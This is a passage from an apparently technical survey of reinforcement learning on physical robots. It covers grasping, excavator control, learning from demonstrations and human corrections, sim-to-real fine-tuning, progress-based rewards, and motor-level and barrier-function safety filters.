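Grasping varied objects from camera images needed far more experience. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), an earlier project at Google, used between 6 and 14 arms at a time over two months to collect more than 800,000 grasp attempts. The network predicted the probability that a gripper movement would lead to a successful grasp. The arm used these predictions to correct its course as it moved, but could not plan beyond the next grasp.

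*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) replaced this prediction with a critic, which could also assign value to a movement that only prepares for a grasp. The robot arms learned to separate blocks that lay close together and to knock over a bottle before picking it up. QT-Opt chooses actions without a policy network. At each step it samples 64 possible actions, keeps the six that the critic rates highest, samples another 64 similar to those and chooses from the results.

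Seven robot arms made 580,000 grasp attempts over four months. This took about 800 robot hours, or about 114 per arm, so the arms were idle for most of the four months. A completely random policy would rarely have grasped anything, so the researchers started with a simple scripted policy that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. They switched to the learned policy when its success rate reached 50%.

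The policy trained on these data succeeded 87% of the time on objects it had never handled. Adding 28,000 attempts collected with the latest policy, less than 5% more data, raised this to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues think the new attempts corrected the critic's overestimates. The older method reached 78% with 900,000 attempts.

The 96% success rate comes from 102 attempts on each of the seven arms, and every grasped object went back into the bin. In a harder test, one arm had 30 attempts per trial to empty a bin of 28 objects. It emptied the bin in two of five trials. Its success rate over all 30 attempts was lower, at 76%, because the last objects were often small and stuck in corners.

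Wu and colleagues help separate the reasons grasping takes so long to learn. They also trained two arms to move objects between bins and a small wheeled robot to drive to a fixed spot.

| Task | Main input | Reward | Real experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Positions and speeds | Every step | 17.5 seconds |
| Walking on one surface | Joint and motion sensors | Every step | 17 minutes |
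| Getting up and walking | Joint and motion sensors | Every step, in stages | 1 hour |
| Driving to a fixed spot | Camera | Every step | 2 hours |
| Moving three balls between bins | Camera and arm sensors | On grasping and releasing | 8 hours |
| Moving one soft object between bins | Colour and depth camera, arm sensors | On grasping and releasing | 10 hours |
| Grasping about 1,000 objects | Camera and gripper sensors | Mainly at the end of an attempt | 800 hours |

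Images make a task harder because the robot has to discover which parts of them matter. A single image in QT-Opt contains about 670,000 numbers. When Kalashnikov and colleagues trained on a fixed set of data, the policy succeeded 53% of the time with images alone. Adding two numbers, whether the gripper was open and its height, raised this to 70%.

Rare rewards slow learning further. In 17 minutes, the walking robot received about 20,000 rewards for how well it was moving. At QT-Opt's average of five seconds per attempt, an arm would learn the outcome of about 200 grasps in the same time. Wu and colleagues gave their arms 1 point for grasping an object, took away 1 for dropping it in the same bin and gave 10 for moving it to the other bin. Rainbow and PPO learned only to grasp the balls and drop them back in the same bin, while the world-model method learned the whole task.

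The largest increase in the table comes with a greater variety of objects. Wu and colleagues' arms learned from images and rare rewards in 8 to 10 hours, but they handled the same few objects throughout. QT-Opt took 800 hours, or about 48 minutes per training object, and produced a policy that could grasp new objects. The comparison is rough because the later experiments also had better algorithms, but it suggests that much of QT-Opt's experience went into learning to generalise.

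### Learning to control an excavator

Learning on the machine is most attractive when no good simulator exists. Hydraulic excavators are hard to simulate because the oil responds late, the joints affect one another and each machine behaves differently. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control via Online Learning*, Nan, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 12.5-ton excavator to move its arm along given paths, starting with randomly initialized networks. A journal published the work in July 2026 as *Efficient model-based reinforcement learning for robot control via online optimization*.

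After every 50 seconds of motion, the learner updates a model that predicts the arm's next speed. It then uses the model to work out how a small change in the policy would have altered the path the arm really took. If g is the tracking error, x the path, u the commands and φ the policy's weights, the calculation has the form

dg/dφ = (∂g/∂x) (∂x/∂u) (∂u/∂φ)

The first factor follows from the definition of the error, and the last follows from the policy network. Only the middle factor, the effect of the commands on the path, requires the learned model.

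Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bucket passed 4 centimetres below its target and that, according to the model, 10% more current to a valve would have raised it by 2 centimetres. The learner increases the current only slightly in that situation, because it keeps each policy change small. Even if 10% more current would really have raised the bucket by only 1 centimetre, the change is in the right direction. Nan and colleagues calculate along a path the arm has already followed, so errors don't build up as they do in imagined sequences.

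They also prove that the average loss compared with the best policy approaches zero if the error in this calculation shrinks fast enough. The proof treats learning the model and learning the policy as separate problems and makes strong assumptions about both, so it is more useful for explaining the design than for predicting results.

The excavator learned from 2.5 hours of motion. In a comparison, its mean error was 4.5 centimetres at an average speed of 52 centimetres per second, while an earlier controller had a mean error of 2.8 centimetres at 20 centimetres per second. The earlier controller had trained with PPO for the equivalent of more than 13,000 hours in a simulator learned from 100 minutes of machine data. Learning directly on the excavator took more machine time but far less practice overall, and its error was smaller relative to its speed.

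When the researchers gave the excavator a heavier boulder to hold, its error doubled at once but returned to about its earlier level after five more rounds, or roughly four minutes of motion. The same algorithm learned to control a soft, cable-driven arm in about 30 minutes.

Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision at Speed*, needed less data on a similar 11.5-ton machine. They train five networks to predict both the arm's next speed and how much it is likely to vary. The program plans with these networks instead of learning a policy. It uses their average prediction to compare thousands of command sequences covering the next 1.2 seconds, carries out the first command of the resulting plan, and plans again, 25 times a second. The networks receive the last 0.6 seconds of positions, speeds and commands because the hydraulics respond slowly. The program also smooths its commands, but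 its plans account for the smoothing, which avoids the problem Smith and colleagues had with their filter.

The reward favours speed only while the arm stays close to the path. Canales and colleagues multiply the reward for progress by

exp(−c²/σ²)

where c measures the distance from the path and σ sets the tolerance. When c equals σ, the arm earns 37% of the reward for its progress, and when c is twice σ it earns less than 2%. Without this factor, a strong reward for progress made the arm cut across the curves.

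They ran one hour-long experiment with each of three versions of the reward. After 20 minutes, the version with a fixed schedule had a mean error of 2.7 centimetres and was about as accurate for its speed as earlier controllers that had used 100 to 150 minutes of data. After 40 minutes, the mean error in all three experiments was below one centimetre. However, this figure measures the distance to the nearest point on the path, regardless of whether the arm is late, and is about half as large as the error that earlier papers report. The saving in data is therefore clearer than the gain in accuracy, and with only one run per version, it is unknown how much the results vary.

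Canales and colleagues also limited the machine at first, starting with two minutes of gentle back-and-forth commands. The program could then use half of the full command range, and this limit rose by ten percentage points a minute until it reached 100%. A separate rule blocked commands that would push a joint beyond its permitted range. Both excavators moved only through the air, without the contact forces that digging would add.

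### A robot at a joystick

Javed and colleagues built a joystick robot to test whether a physical robot can keep learning for days. A camera films a small screen, and three motors move the stick and press the button of an ordinary Atari controller. Square codes beside the picture signal when the robot has gained or lost points. The whole system costs less than $1,000.

The robot learned six games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Javed and colleagues ran each game four or five times with the same settings, for about five and a half hours per run. The robot's average reward rose in every game, and results were similar across runs of the same game. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

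The reliability came from earlier repairs. Screws worked loose until the researchers glued the threads. They also replaced motors that had worn plastic gears with metal-geared ones, and a broken plastic connecting part with a metal one. The joystick had probably worn out because, by default, the motors pushed harder the further the stick was from its target, which made the stick jerk. The researchers reduced this effect and relied more on a force that builds up for as long as the stick is off target.

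This made the movement smoother but created a new danger. If something blocked the stick, the force kept building until the current shot up and the motor shut down, and somebody had to restart it. A high-current reflex, a short program that constantly checks each motor, solved this. If the current exceeds 1,200 milliamps, the program makes the motor's present position its new target and switches off its force for a thousandth of a second. The reflex works the same way whatever the policy has learned, so even a very bad policy can't hold a motor against an obstacle. It is a simple mechanism similar to the safety filter, and it protects the robot without predicting anything. After these changes, the robots ran for weeks with no significant wear.

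The joystick still takes 165 milliseconds to respond. The robot chooses an action every 67 milliseconds, so it makes two more choices before the joystick has finished responding to the first. Its network therefore receives a running summary of its recent actions along with the camera image. The program also sends each action before starting the next learning update, so that learning does not add to the delay.

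Policies with six hours of experience performed worse on a second robot in all six games. If the two robots were equivalent, the chance of the second doing worse in all six would be 1 in 64. The drop was largest in games that depend on precise timing. In two games, the researchers let the program continue learning on the second robot, and its performance improved.

Figure's ten humanoids could share one policy, but that policy had been trained on simulated robots with varied physical properties, whereas the joystick policies had been trained on only one robot. Learning on a single physical robot avoids the sim-to-real gap but can leave a smaller gap between that robot and other robots.

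Wu and colleagues also warn that hours of learning can wear robots enough that they need repairs. One of their arms had learned after sunset, and its performance collapsed when sunlight reached the bins the next morning. It recovered after about five more hours of learning.

### Getting back to the start

The joystick robot could run unattended partly because an Atari game restarts by itself. In the football experiment, an operator put the robot and ball back after each attempt, and the learner recorded no data during these resets.

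Some tasks allow the robot to do this work itself. QT-Opt's arms dropped each object back into the bin, and a camera determined the reward by checking whether something had fallen. People still exchanged the objects every four hours during the working day, but left the arms alone at night and at weekends. Wu and colleagues' wheeled robot briefly moved at random after every 100 steps to reach a new starting point. One of their arms could have lost its object in a corner of the bin, so they tied the object to the gripper with string. The arm sometimes used the string to pull the object out before grasping it.

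Another solution is to learn the reset as a second task. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) trains one policy to attempt the task and another that earns reward for returning to the starting state. In the plug task, the first would push the plug in and the second would pull it out and lift it above the socket. The two policies take turns, so the robot can practise continuously, and a person steps in only when the reset policy fails.

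The reset policy's critic also provides a warning by estimating how well the robot could return after each action the first policy proposes. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over, much as the recovery policy does in Recovery RL. This test is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety as the ability to return, but it uses a learned estimate instead of a calculation over possible worlds. As the reset policy improves, the robot can venture further from the start.

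Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation, where it greatly reduced the number of manual resets. Some are still needed early in training, because the critic also has to learn from failures. Using several critics and trusting the lowest estimate makes the robot more careful, but it also interrupts some attempts that would have been harmless.

Researchers have since used related ideas on walking robots. In 2020, Ha and colleagues trained a Minitaur in about an hour and a half to walk both forwards and backwards, so that practising one direction brought it back for the other. Smith and colleagues used an existing reset policy to get their robot back on its feet after falls. An earlier project had trained that policy for a million simulated steps, so the robot had to learn only walking from scratch. When it reached the edge of the training area, people picked it up and turned it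 round. The program detected that no foot was touching the ground, gave a reward of 0 and continued training.

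## Learning on physical robots from demonstrations, corrections and pretrained policies

Many physical robots that learn delicate tasks can already do them some of the time before RL begins. That ability may come from human demonstrations, a simulator or a large pretrained policy. RL then only has to improve behaviour that sometimes works, which takes far fewer trials than discovering it through random exploration. Several groups report near-perfect success after minutes or hours of practice, though they measure that time in different ways.

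### Waiting for the first success

If each trial succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p trials on average. At 30 seconds per trial, a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of success, as on the 20-step lock, takes almost a year to get its first reward. With a one-in-five chance, it takes two and a half minutes. After 50 trials it has about ten successes and 40 failures, and the critic can begin learning to distinguish them.

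False rewards also harm learning less when the robot often succeeds. Suppose the camera system that assigns rewards misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures. In 100 trials, a robot that succeeds 20% of the time receives 19 correct rewards and four false ones. A robot that succeeds 1% of the time receives about one correct reward and five false ones, so it learns mostly from the camera system's mistakes.

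### Demonstrations in every batch

The simplest way to give a robot a head start is to put a handful of demonstrations in the replay buffer. RLPD, a version of soft actor-critic that Ball and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the learner using them. According to *SERL*, RLPD draws half of every training batch from the stored data and half from the robot's own experience. It also makes many updates per step and rescales the signals inside the critic to keep those updates stable.

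The equal split matters more as the robot's own data accumulate. If 20 demonstrations supply 2,000 steps and the robot has collected 18,000 of its own, uniform sampling would draw only a tenth of each batch from the demonstrations. RLPD still draws half, so it replays each demonstrated step nine times as often as each of the robot's own. The critic therefore keeps training on successful endings even when the robot is mostly failing.

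SERL packages RLPD with tools for rewards and resets. Given 20 demonstrations of each task, it learned circuit board insertion in 20 minutes and cable routing in 31, according to *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot training that also compares earlier systems.

Demonstrations show how to complete a task, but they rarely show how to correct the mistakes a half-trained policy makes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let a person take over during training. In their system, HIL-SERL, an operator watches the arm and steers it with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from. The program stores the operator's actions in both the demonstration data and the robot's own data, so it replays them often. It stores the policy's actions only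 in the robot's data.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the critic then overestimates how well the policy will do. They found that making short, specific corrections and letting the robot explore between them worked better.

Before training, people recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task and spent about five minutes collecting roughly 1,200 examples of success and failure for a classifier that supplies the reward. The system then learned twelve skills, including inserting a memory module, fitting a car dashboard with two arms and flipping an object in a pan. Eleven took 1 to 2.5 hours each to learn, and the twelfth, threading a flexible timing belt over two pulleys, took six.

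Luo and colleagues report 100% success on all twelve tasks. Policies trained only to imitate people, with the same amount of human data, averaged 49.7% and succeeded on the timing belt task 2% of the time. The RL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. It is hard for a policy to outperform the person it imitates, but RL can remove that person's hesitations. In one task, the arm used a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower, which happens too fast for anyone to correct. The robot started with only 30 demonstrations, yet RL raised success from 8% to 100% in an hour and a quarter.

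### Small corrections to large policies

Another approach starts with a complete policy and learns only how to adjust it. In residual learning, the base policy stays fixed and a small network adds a correction δ to each action:

a = a_base + δ, with every part of δ between −β and β

If an action consists of six numbers between −1 and 1, and a β of 0.05 limits the correction to each number to ±0.05, the possible corrections fill only one part in 64 million of the full range of actions. The robot searches this small region around behaviour that nearly works, but the correction can't fix a base policy whose actions are too far off. ResFiT (Ankile et al., 2025) uses off-policy RL to train such a correction for a policy that imitates demonstrations.

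The base policy is increasingly a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. A VLA can often bring a plug to the socket but then fail over the last millimetre of insertion. Its billions of weights make it slow to retrain, and its internal representation of a scene is too large for a small critic to learn from quickly.

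In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) train a network to compress the VLA's internal signals into a short list of numbers, the RL token. A second network learns to reconstruct the original signals from the token, which works only if the token keeps most of the information. Both networks train on demonstrations of the task. The researchers then freeze the VLA and the network that produces the token, and train a small policy and critic on the robot.

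The small policy receives the VLA's proposed actions ã and learns to improve on them by maximising

Q(x, a) − β‖a − ã‖²

where x combines the token with the robot's own position readings, and β here sets the penalty for departing from the proposal. Early in training, the easiest thing for the policy to learn is to copy ã. The program therefore hides the proposal in half of the training examples, which forces the policy to learn to act without it.

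The policy also chooses actions for ten control steps at a time. The robot takes 50 steps a second, and the hardest part of each task lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 steps. Grouping the steps in tens means that credit for a reward has to be passed back through only 25 to 100 decisions. A version that chose actions one step at a time couldn't reliably match the original VLA.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Each task started with one to ten hours of demonstrations. The robot then made 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced 15 minutes to five hours of data. Success at the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA was already reliable with the Ethernet cable, so RL mainly made it faster, and half of the robot's insertions were quicker than every human demonstration. When the first push failed,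 the robot kept pressing and wiggled the connector, although nobody had demonstrated this.

On the Ethernet task, Xu and colleagues also tried four other methods with the same amount of data. Imitating the operator's corrections and DSRL both gave similar success but slower movements. DSRL steers a frozen VLA through its random input, much as SCORE does. HIL-SERL and a residual method that corrected one step at a time failed to learn.

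*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the VLA itself. At each decision, the VLA proposes eight short action sequences, and a small network makes an edited copy of each. The robot carries out whichever of the 16 the critic scores highest. The critic is a REDQ-style ensemble, which limits overestimation. The VLA continues to learn by imitation, which avoids backpropagating the critic's gradients through the whole model. An operator can take over at any point, as in HIL-SERL.

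The eight test tasks included flipping a toy egg with a spatula, potting a pool ball, putting a flower into a bottle and plugging in a string of lights. After imitating 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, the VLA succeeded in an average of 20.5 out of 30 attempts. With an average of 19.1 minutes of further robot data, it succeeded in all 30 attempts on every task. Imitating corrections without RL averaged only 22.1 successes. With 30 successes in 30 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is 9.5% for any single task. Pooling all 240 attempts gives a limit of 1.2% for the average over the eight tasks.

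Dong and colleagues then removed parts of the system in tests on the egg and on picking up a cube. The robot still reached 30 out of 30 without any corrections, and also when the VLA started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, but it needed more practice each time. With the VLA frozen, the robot didn't reach 30 out of 30 within the same number of steps.

### How a robot can unlearn a simulated skill

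The starting policy can also come from a simulator, but further learning on the robot may then destroy that policy. In more than 100 training runs on three robots, As and colleagues studied why this happens. An arm had to find, grasp and lift a cube using small greyscale images. A four-legged Unitree Go1 followed joystick commands, and a fast remote-controlled car had to park at a given spot.

All three policies worked in simulation and did worse on hardware. The arm reached the cube but often failed to grip it, and the car overshot. Policies trained with PPO also lost performance, so the algorithm was not the cause. The researchers created part of the walking robot's gap themselves by limiting forward speeds in simulation to a third of the usual range, to leave the robot something to learn.

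A standard learner could make these policies even worse. Its critic has learned what actions are worth in the simulator. On the real robot, the same actions have different results and lead to unfamiliar states, where some of the critic's estimates are far too high. The policy follows these estimates into even less familiar states, where the critic is less reliable still. As and colleagues call this a downward spiral.

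Their analysis treats it as a race between the critic and the policy. Let e be the size of the critic's error when a round of updates begins. If each critic update leaves at most a fraction q of the error, and the learner makes M of them before it changes the policy, the change differs from the one a fully adjusted critic would have produced by at most

η c qᴹ e

where η is the policy's learning rate and c measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the policy. With q = 0.9, a single critic update leaves 90% of the error, while 20 updates leave 12%. In simulated tests, As and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a thirtieth. Together the two changes would shrink the distortion more than 200-fold. The formula is an approximation that holds near a well-adjusted critic, so it explains the remedy better than it predicts how any particular robot will behave.

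Slower policy updates were the most important remedy on hardware. All three robots improved with 20 critic updates per policy update and a lower policy learning rate, but none improved with the usual one-to-one schedule. Each setting had only three runs per robot, but the same result on three such different machines is unlikely to be due to chance.

Old data help by keeping e small, because the critic then has to fit a mix of experience that changes gradually. As and colleagues start with half old and half new data and phase out the old data, since these come from a simulator whose physics are wrong. In another test, each robot went through four training sessions in a row, reusing all the data from its earlier sessions, and learned faster and more reliably as the data accumulated. Starting with a larger share of new data gave better performance but less stable learning.

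If the old data are no longer available, the robot can first run its unchanged policy to fill the buffer. This took 5,000 steps on the arm and the walking robot and 1,250 on the car. Without it, the arm still learned well, but the walking robot and the car lost a good deal of performance at first.

With these precautions, the arm lifted the cube almost every time after about ten minutes, including resets and data transfer. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 trials, or at most 83 seconds of driving. A person put the robots back after each trial.

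### Rewards for partial progress

Most of these manipulation systems reward the robot only when it finishes the task. An arm that gets the plug halfway in and then drops it earns the same as one that never finds the socket. *Event2Reward* trains a model to estimate from camera images how much of the task is complete, as a number p between 0 and 1. The robot's reward at each step becomes

r + γp′ − p

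where p′ is the estimate after the step. If the arm drops the plug and the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.3, that step costs the robot about 0.3.

The robot can't collect extra reward by moving the plug back and forth, because the added terms cancel over a whole trial except for the first and last estimates. The program sets the last estimate to zero, so every policy that starts from the same state gains or loses the same total, and the best policy doesn't change.

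Rewarding a robot for estimated progress is risky when the estimate is wrong. Earlier progress models learned mainly from the time elapsed in successful demonstrations, where progress only rises. Such a model may score any movement as progress and reward the arm while it drops the plug. *Event2Reward* added recordings of failed and clumsy attempts in which annotators had marked drops, stalls and recoveries. They don't have to decide how much progress remains after a drop, only that there is less than before.

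Both kinds of label were necessary. In simulated tests, a model that continued training only on the before-and-after comparisons judged them most accurately, but its estimates stayed so close to zero that they added almost nothing to the reward. The time labels spread the estimates over a useful range.

The researchers trained each policy on Franka arms for 30 minutes, including resets, and repeated every experiment three times. They used SERL for inserting a plug, a memory module and an Ethernet connector. Average success was 60% with the new reward, 37.8% with the best earlier progress model and 23.3% with a reward only for finishing. On three easier tasks, which used DSRL and a pretrained VLA, success was 90% with the new reward and 66.7% with the reward only for finishing.

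They also timed plug insertion with each reward. The progress reward took 15 minutes to produce ten successes in a row, and the simple one took about 45. This is much weaker evidence than the repeated experiments, because there was only one run with each reward and a policy that succeeds 75% of the time has a 5.6% chance of ten successes in any given ten trials.

### What the minutes leave out

The half hour on the robot was a tiny part of the experience behind these results. *Event2Reward*'s model had first trained on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and videos of people handling objects, 40,000 times as much. Large VLAs learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, according to Xu and colleagues. Engineers can reuse a pretrained model, so not all of this experience should be counted toward one task. But even if 20,000 hours were divided among 1,000 tasks, each task's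 share would be 20 hours, far more than the robot's own practice.

The costs that recur with each new task are also easy to overlook.

| System | Demonstrations per task | Reported robot time | What the time covers | Human work during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SERL* | 20 | 20 and 31 minutes | Motion, resets, planned stops and computing | No corrections |
| Luo and colleagues | 20 to 30 | 1 to 6 hours | Motion, planned stops and computing | Corrections and some resets |
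| Xu and colleagues | 1 to 10 hours | 15 minutes to 5 hours | Recorded data only | Success labels, handovers, optional corrections |
| Dong and colleagues | 10 to 40 | 14 to 35 minutes | Recorded data only | Corrections and some resets |
| As and colleagues, arm | None (simulator) | About 10 minutes | Motion, resets and data transfer | Resets |

The differences in the fourth column can change a comparison. Dong and colleagues report 14 minutes for picking up a cube. Their robot took 8,000 steps at ten a second, or about 13 minutes of motion, so the reported figure leaves out the time between trials. Luo and colleagues report 75 minutes for pressing a cable into a clip, but Ankile and colleagues list only 28,000 stored steps for that task, or 47 minutes of motion. EXPO-FT's average task took about a quarter as many minutes as the cable task, but about two fifths as many steps. Both comparisons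 are rough because the tasks differ.

Overhead can take much longer than the practice itself. Ankile and colleagues timed one session in which 104 minutes of recorded motion took 5.2 hours, three times as long. In Xu and colleagues' Ethernet experiment, the first five minutes of data on the difficult part took about 40 minutes to collect. If the same threefold ratio applied to EXPO-FT, its 19 minutes would take about an hour. That would still be quick, but an engineer planning a day's work needs to know whether a reported time includes overhead.

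The amount of human labour is the hardest figure to find in these papers. Luo and colleagues report the operator's intervention rate only as a curve over time. Ankile and colleagues label every moment of their data, so the human share is known exactly. In their marker-insertion task, a person controlled the arm for 42 of the 91 minutes of training data, including demonstrations. A person also has to watch while the robot acts by itself. In Xu and colleagues' system, that person judges each of up to 1,000 attempts and decides when the small policy should take over from the VLA.

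If the robot is doing useful work while it learns, an operator who steps in also gets the job done, which can offset some of the effort of supervision. In Ankile and colleagues' experiments, the person and the robot together completed 98% of the 1,009 supervised trials, even though the robot alone often failed.

### From one workbench to another

HIL-SERL has done much worse in other laboratories than in the one that developed it. Dong and colleagues ran it on four of their tasks, and it averaged 5.5 successes in 30 attempts. It flipped the toy egg 13 times out of 30. Luo and colleagues' arm had flipped an object in a pan every time, but it held the pan and didn't have to slide a spatula under the object. Given more practice than the other methods, HIL-SERL picked up the cube 27 times out of 30 but still potted the pool ball only 13 times.

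Xu and colleagues attribute HIL-SERL's failure on their Ethernet task to two differences from the original setup. Their robot ran at 50 steps a second instead of 10, so each trial involved five times as many decisions. It also lacked the virtual boundary that had kept the original arm close to its target. SERL also did poorly in the *Event2Reward* experiments, with 23.3% success after 30 minutes, although its developers had reported near-perfect policies in 25 to 50 minutes.

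All these groups ran HIL-SERL as a baseline for a new method, and they had more reason to tune the new method. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, compares its method with the public HIL-SERL code adapted to a different arm. Unfamiliarity with HIL-SERL can't explain every failure, though, since Charles Xu and Sergey Levine worked on both HIL-SERL and *RL Token*. A replication by a group with no competing method would be stronger evidence.

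Ankile and colleagues found a more specific cause, the range of starting positions, by varying it in simulation while keeping the basic task the same. The robot had to fit a square nut over a peg. When the nut started within a strip of 0.5 by 11.5 centimetres and the peg was fixed, RLPD succeeded 84% of the time and HIL-SERL 94%. When the nut could start anywhere in an area about 200 times as large and the peg's position also varied, their success rates fell to 0% and 2%.

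The original experiments mostly used narrow ranges. For the cable clip, Luo and colleagues varied the position by four centimetres and the angle by ten degrees. In other tasks they moved the arm's starting point and kept the target fixed. Their program describes every movement relative to the gripper, which helps the policy cope with a shifted target. But a few dozen trials can cover only a few centimetres of variation, not a wide table.

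Learning can take far more practice when object positions vary widely. Ankile and colleagues cite RL-100, a system that learned to load and clear an orange juicer with the fruit anywhere on a 29 by 20 centimetre tray. It needed 109 demonstrations and 31.5 hours on the robot.

The Mulligan method tries to concentrate practice on the starting positions where a policy fails most often. One policy from the same work succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. It failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and less than 1% elsewhere. Fifty trials spread evenly would produce about seven failures to learn from, while fifty in the difficult quarter would produce about 27.

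Nobody knows beforehand where the difficult quarter is, so Mulligan sends the robot back to positions where it recently failed and uses the remaining trials for positions as far as possible from any it has tried. The operator sometimes also demonstrates the whole task from the same start. If the robot drops a nut, a correction only teaches it to pick the nut up again, whereas a full demonstration shows how to carry it without dropping it. In the marker task, these extra demonstrations raised success after the first round from 14% to 38%, but by the second round the robot did equally well without them.

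The researchers tested the method on three physical tasks, with objects spread over tens of centimetres and, in two of the tasks, turned to any angle. Mulligan combined with a critic succeeded 10 to 34 percentage points more often than ordinary imitation of corrections with evenly spread starting positions. The people running the 2,550 test trials didn't know which policy they were testing. The physical comparison changed both the starting positions and the learning method, but in simulation, changing the starting positions alone also raised the success rate. On the hardest physical task, the robot seated only half of the cable clips.

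Even careful tests like these measure a policy's performance only in the place where it was trained. Ankile and colleagues mention a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but in none of eight from identical starting positions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. The training recipe seems to transfer better than the policy. Dong and colleagues used the same recipe for all eight tasks, adjusting only a few settings, such as how far the small network could alter an action. But every task needed its own demonstrations, success detector and practice.

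## Keeping physical robots safe while they learn

A robot that learns on hardware keeps trying actions whose results nobody has checked. Engineers therefore put protective layers between the policy and the motors, and design these layers to work however bad the policy is. The lowest layers rely on a few measurements from the motors and can react within about a millisecond. Higher layers use a model of the robot and its surroundings, so they can prevent more kinds of accident, but only while the model is accurate.

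### Limits at the motors

The simplest layer caps the current, torque or speed of each motor, as the high-current reflex did on the joystick robot. The cap protects motors and gears, but an impact too weak to damage a motor can still bruise a person's hand.

To protect people, engineers can limit the energy of a possible collision. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a small arm to pick up objects such as screws from a person's open palm, where the gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand. The policy learned in simulation. On the real arm, a program capped the kinetic energy of the moving parts:

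½mv² ≤ 0.30 joules

With a mass m of 0.93 kilograms, this allows speeds v of up to 0.80 metres per second. If the policy commands a higher speed, the program reduces it without changing the direction.

The energy cap limits force only indirectly. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, a collision with energy E produces a peak force of √(2Ek). A 0.30-joule collision therefore stays below 50 newtons, the limit that Mulkana and colleagues chose, only if the contact is softer than about 4 newtons per millimetre. A hand resting on a hard table may be stiffer than that. An energy cap also does not prevent a slow squeeze, because an arm that has trapped a hand hardly moves while its motors press harder. Preventing this requires a separate limit on force.

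Compliant control makes the arm give way when it meets resistance. In its most common form, impedance control, the motors imitate a spring and a damper:

F = K(x_target − x) − Dv

Here x is the arm's position, v its speed, K the stiffness of the imitated spring and D its damping. Suppose K is 500 newtons per metre and a policy mistakenly places the target 2 centimetres inside the rim of the socket. The arm comes to rest pressing on the rim with 10 newtons, whereas a stiff controller might keep pushing until something broke. But a target 10 centimetres inside the rim would produce 50 newtons, so the program must also limit how far ahead of the arm the target can move. Mulkana and colleagues object that compliant control does not by itself guarantee a maximum force, and that engineers often have to retune it because people's hands differ in stiffness.

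An arm can stay within all these limits and still push a glass off the table, because none of them depends on where the arm is.

### Control barrier functions

Safety filters use a model of the robot and its surroundings, so they can take its position into account. Many rely on a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when state x is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter allows an action u only if

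ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge.

Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall, currently 0.3 metres. If the robot approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v. With α = 2 per second, the condition becomes v ≤ 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second. If the policy commands 1.0, the filter cuts the speed to 0.6. At 0.1 metres the limit is 0.2, so the robot slows down as it nears the wall, without ever reaching it. The filter leaves approaches below the limit and all retreats unchanged.

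When a robot has several joints and limits, the filter computes the permitted action closest to the policy's output by minimising ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to one barrier condition for each limit. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step.

The wall calculation assumes that the robot adjusts its speed continuously. At ten decisions a second, the robot travels 6 centimetres before its next decision and is still 24 centimetres from the wall. It would hit the wall before it could slow down if it made only one decision a second. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove that the continuous rule still holds for short time steps, with an error that approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

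Most robots also control torque or acceleration instead of setting their speed directly. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, therefore write every limit as a limit on acceleration. For a joint with speed q̇ and maximum speed q̇₊, the rule is

q̈ ≤ λ(q̇₊ − q̇)

With λ = 10 per second, a joint that is 0.1 radians per second below its maximum speed may accelerate at no more than 1 radian per second squared. Similar rules keep joints within their range of motion and stop the robot's limbs from hitting each other.

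This filter was added to finished policies, so the tests concern deployment, not learning. On hardware, a Unitree H1 humanoid with a policy trained to respect its limits still broke them 10.04 times a second. The filter reduced this to 0.80. On a Kinova arm, it eliminated violations.

The filtered humanoid had no violations in simulation, so those that remained on hardware came from differences between the model and the robot. Muraccioli and colleagues suspect that their estimate of outside forces lags when a foot strikes the ground. They show that if such errors change a joint's acceleration by at most δ, its speed can exceed the limit by up to δ/λ. With λ = 20, an error of 2 rad/s² would allow an excess of 0.1 rad/s, which is tolerable if the engineer has set the limit a little low.

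Larger errors can cause a filter to fail. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of several barrier filters on a simulated drone. With policies trained by PPO, all but one of the variants left between 2% and 11% of episodes unsafe. The exception, which was meant to limit forward speed, left 73% unsafe. Forward speed is harder to control because the effect of a command depends on the drone's tilt. The guarantee also fails when no action satisfies all the limits.

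### Looking further ahead

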